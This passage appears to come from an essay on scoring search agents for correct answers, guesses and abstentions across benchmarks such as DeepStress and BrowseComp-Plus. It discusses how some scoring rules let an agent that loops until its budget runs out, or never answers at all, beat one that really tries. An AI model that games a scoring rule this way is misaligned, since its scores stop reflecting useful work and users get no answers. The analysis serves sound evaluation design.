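AA-Omniscience doesn't involve searching. When an agent searches, whether it should have declined depends on what it could find, and Rousseau and colleagues built this into the reliability-aware score for DeepStress. They multiply three shares of the documents the agent received:

ρ = share from trustworthy sources × share relevant × share accurate

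Each run then earns

- 1 for a correct answer
- 1 − ρ for an abstention or an exhausted search budget
- 0 for a wrong answer or a missing answer tag.

If all the documents are good, ρ is 1 and a non-answer gets no credit, so an agent that always declines scores 0. If all the documents are bad in some way, ρ is 0 and a non-answer gets as much credit as a right answer.

Answering gives a higher expected score than returning no answer if p > 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, this is the same as the earlier threshold with λ = 1. With good documents the threshold is zero, so the score equals accuracy and rewards guessing just as much. The score discourages unsupported answers only when the evidence is poor.

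| | Correct, bad documents | Reliability-aware score, bad documents | Reliability-aware score, good documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini (low effort) | 41% | 90% | 71% |
| gpt-5-mini (high effort) | 27% | 96% | 63% |
| Search-R1 | 35% | 37% | 80% |
| AutoRefine | 28% | 28% | 67% |

The bad-document columns average the scenarios with irrelevant, false and untrustworthy documents. Search-R1 does best of the four with good documents but gets almost no credit for caution with bad ones, because it keeps answering.

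The 96% for gpt-5-mini at high effort needs careful interpretation because most of it comes from runs that used all 100 searches and then returned no answer. Rousseau and colleagues credit exhausted budgets so that they can compare systems under different search limits, and they acknowledge that this is a simplification. With bad documents, an agent stuck in a loop would get a perfect score. High effort costs about 18 times as much as low effort per point of this score, so a reader who looks at both the score and the cost can see the problem.

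They suggest that an agent that exhausts its budget might instead earn 0.5 − ρ, since a clear "I don't know" is more useful than silence. But with good documents (ρ = 1), this would be −0.5, lower than the 0 for a wrong answer. A reward of (1 − ρ)/2 would avoid that by giving 0 in this case.

The treatment of missing answer tags also affects scores a lot. With irrelevant documents, AutoRefine answered 7.1% of questions correctly and left out the tag on 61.9%. It scores about 7% if a missing tag gets no credit, but would score 69% if a missing tag got the same credit as an exhausted budget. The two failures are much the same for the user, since neither produces an answer or a false claim. A developer might still want to give no credit for a missing tag because better formatting could fix it, but they would probably also want to fix an agent that never stops searching. Both failures should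 get credit if the aim is to measure harm to users, but only explicit abstention should if the aim is to measure good behaviour.

Including trustworthiness in ρ is also debatable. An agent that finds the right answer on junk websites still gets full credit for declining to give it. Rousseau and colleagues think an agent shouldn't have to rely on a source that looks unreliable. That seems reasonable for medical advice but perhaps too forgiving for a trivia question, where the agent could give the answer and mention that the source is poor.

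### The case for counting non-answers as wrong

Someone defending plain accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus could point out that every question has an answer in the collection. An agent that says "I don't know" may be honest, but it has still failed the task, and a benchmark should record that.

The penalty rule still counts a non-answer as a failure, because it gives a non-answer 0, just as accuracy does. It lowers the score only for a wrong answer, which can also mislead someone. Having the right title somewhere in the collection doesn't help a user who receives the wrong one.

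**These questions test persistence.** They are hard because the evidence is hard to find, and a good agent keeps looking after many failed searches. A defender of the penalty might say that agents will learn to stop searching if stopping isn't penalized.

An agent that stops still loses its chance to earn a point. If searching doesn't lower the score, another search is worth making under both accuracy and the penalty rule whenever it might lead to a convincing answer. The rules differ only when the agent reaches the end without one, where accuracy rewards guessing and the penalty rule rewards admitting failure.

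Small agents almost never answer BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly from memory, so blind guesses barely raise their accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a fairly good measure of successful searching on this benchmark, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers the agents returned along with the correct ones.

**A user may need an answer.** In the bread example, finding the paper is hard, but checking a proposed title takes three web pages. A researcher with a deadline might much prefer an uncertain title to nothing.

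We can work out how uncertain it could be. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and checking any answer costs v. A right answer is then worth 1 − v and a wrong one −v, so on average the user gains

p(1 − v) − (1 − p)v = p − v

If the effort of checking a guess equals 5% of the value of a correct answer, a guess with a 6% chance of being right is still worth having. This is the best argument for penalizing wrong answers only very slightly on BrowseComp-style questions.

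The argument for guessing doesn't apply to users who can't or won't check the answer. It is also stronger if the agent says it is guessing. BrowseComp-Plus already asks for a confidence percentage, and a benchmark could score that with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence would get a penalty of 0.81, while one given with 10% confidence would get only 0.01. Ravikumar recommends reporting a measure like this for the answers a model commits to, alongside the share of questions it declines. The user gets a candidate answer to check, and the scoring rewards the agent for stating its confidence accurately.

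**The most serious objection for small agents is that credit for non-answers can reward an agent that barely tries.** In the SimpleQA results, a program that never answers beats every model, and on τ-bench an agent that returned nothing did better than GPT-4o. Search benchmarks could have the same problem. At high effort, gpt-oss-20B got 35% of BrowseComp-Plus questions right. If all its other answers were wrong, it would score −30 with λ = 1, while a program that returned no answers, without searching at all, would score 0.

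Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in advance. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and that a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This penalty is the earlier formula solved for λ. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (For 75% the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) An agent that judges its chances correctly can then decline whenever answering would lose points on average, so it shouldn't expect to score below zero. It will beat the silent program as long as it has some answers it can be confident in.

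Stating the penalty also addresses the complaint that any choice of λ is arbitrary, because the same agent could be tested under several penalties. A good agent would answer nearly every question at λ = 0. At λ = 9, it would give only the answers it was most confident in, and no more than about 10% of them should be wrong.

Small agents may not be able to weigh their confidence against a stated penalty when deciding whether to answer. OpenAI argues that a small model can find it easier to know its limits, because a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge how confident to be. That may hold for whole subjects, but Liu, Sun and colleagues found that small models' confidence was a poor guide to when they could skip a search. When Zhang and colleagues told agents the reward for a right answer and the penalty for each search, the smaller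 ones mostly ignored the trade-off. That experiment penalized searches rather than mistakes, so it is only weak evidence that a small agent's poor score under a stated penalty for wrong answers might partly reflect trouble following the rule.

A benchmark can also withhold credit for stopping while the evidence is within reach. It could mix ordinary questions with others whose supporting documents the researchers have removed, as Chandradevan and colleagues did. Declining would earn 0 on the first kind and 1 on the second, and a wrong answer would cost 1 on both. Here is an invented example with 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones:

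| | Answerable questions | Score | Unanswerable questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 50 right, 10 wrong, 20 declined | 40 | 15 declined, 5 wrong | 10 |
| Agent that always guesses | 55 right, 25 wrong | 30 | 20 wrong | −20 |
| Agent that never tries | 80 declined | 0 | 20 declined | 20 |

Adding the two scores would put the agent that never tries ahead of the one that always guesses, by 20 to 10. Keeping the scores separate shows that the agent that never tries finds nothing even when the evidence is available. Researchers can build a test like this only with a fixed collection of documents, because on the live web they can't be sure the evidence was out of reach, so they can't tell whether declining deserved credit.
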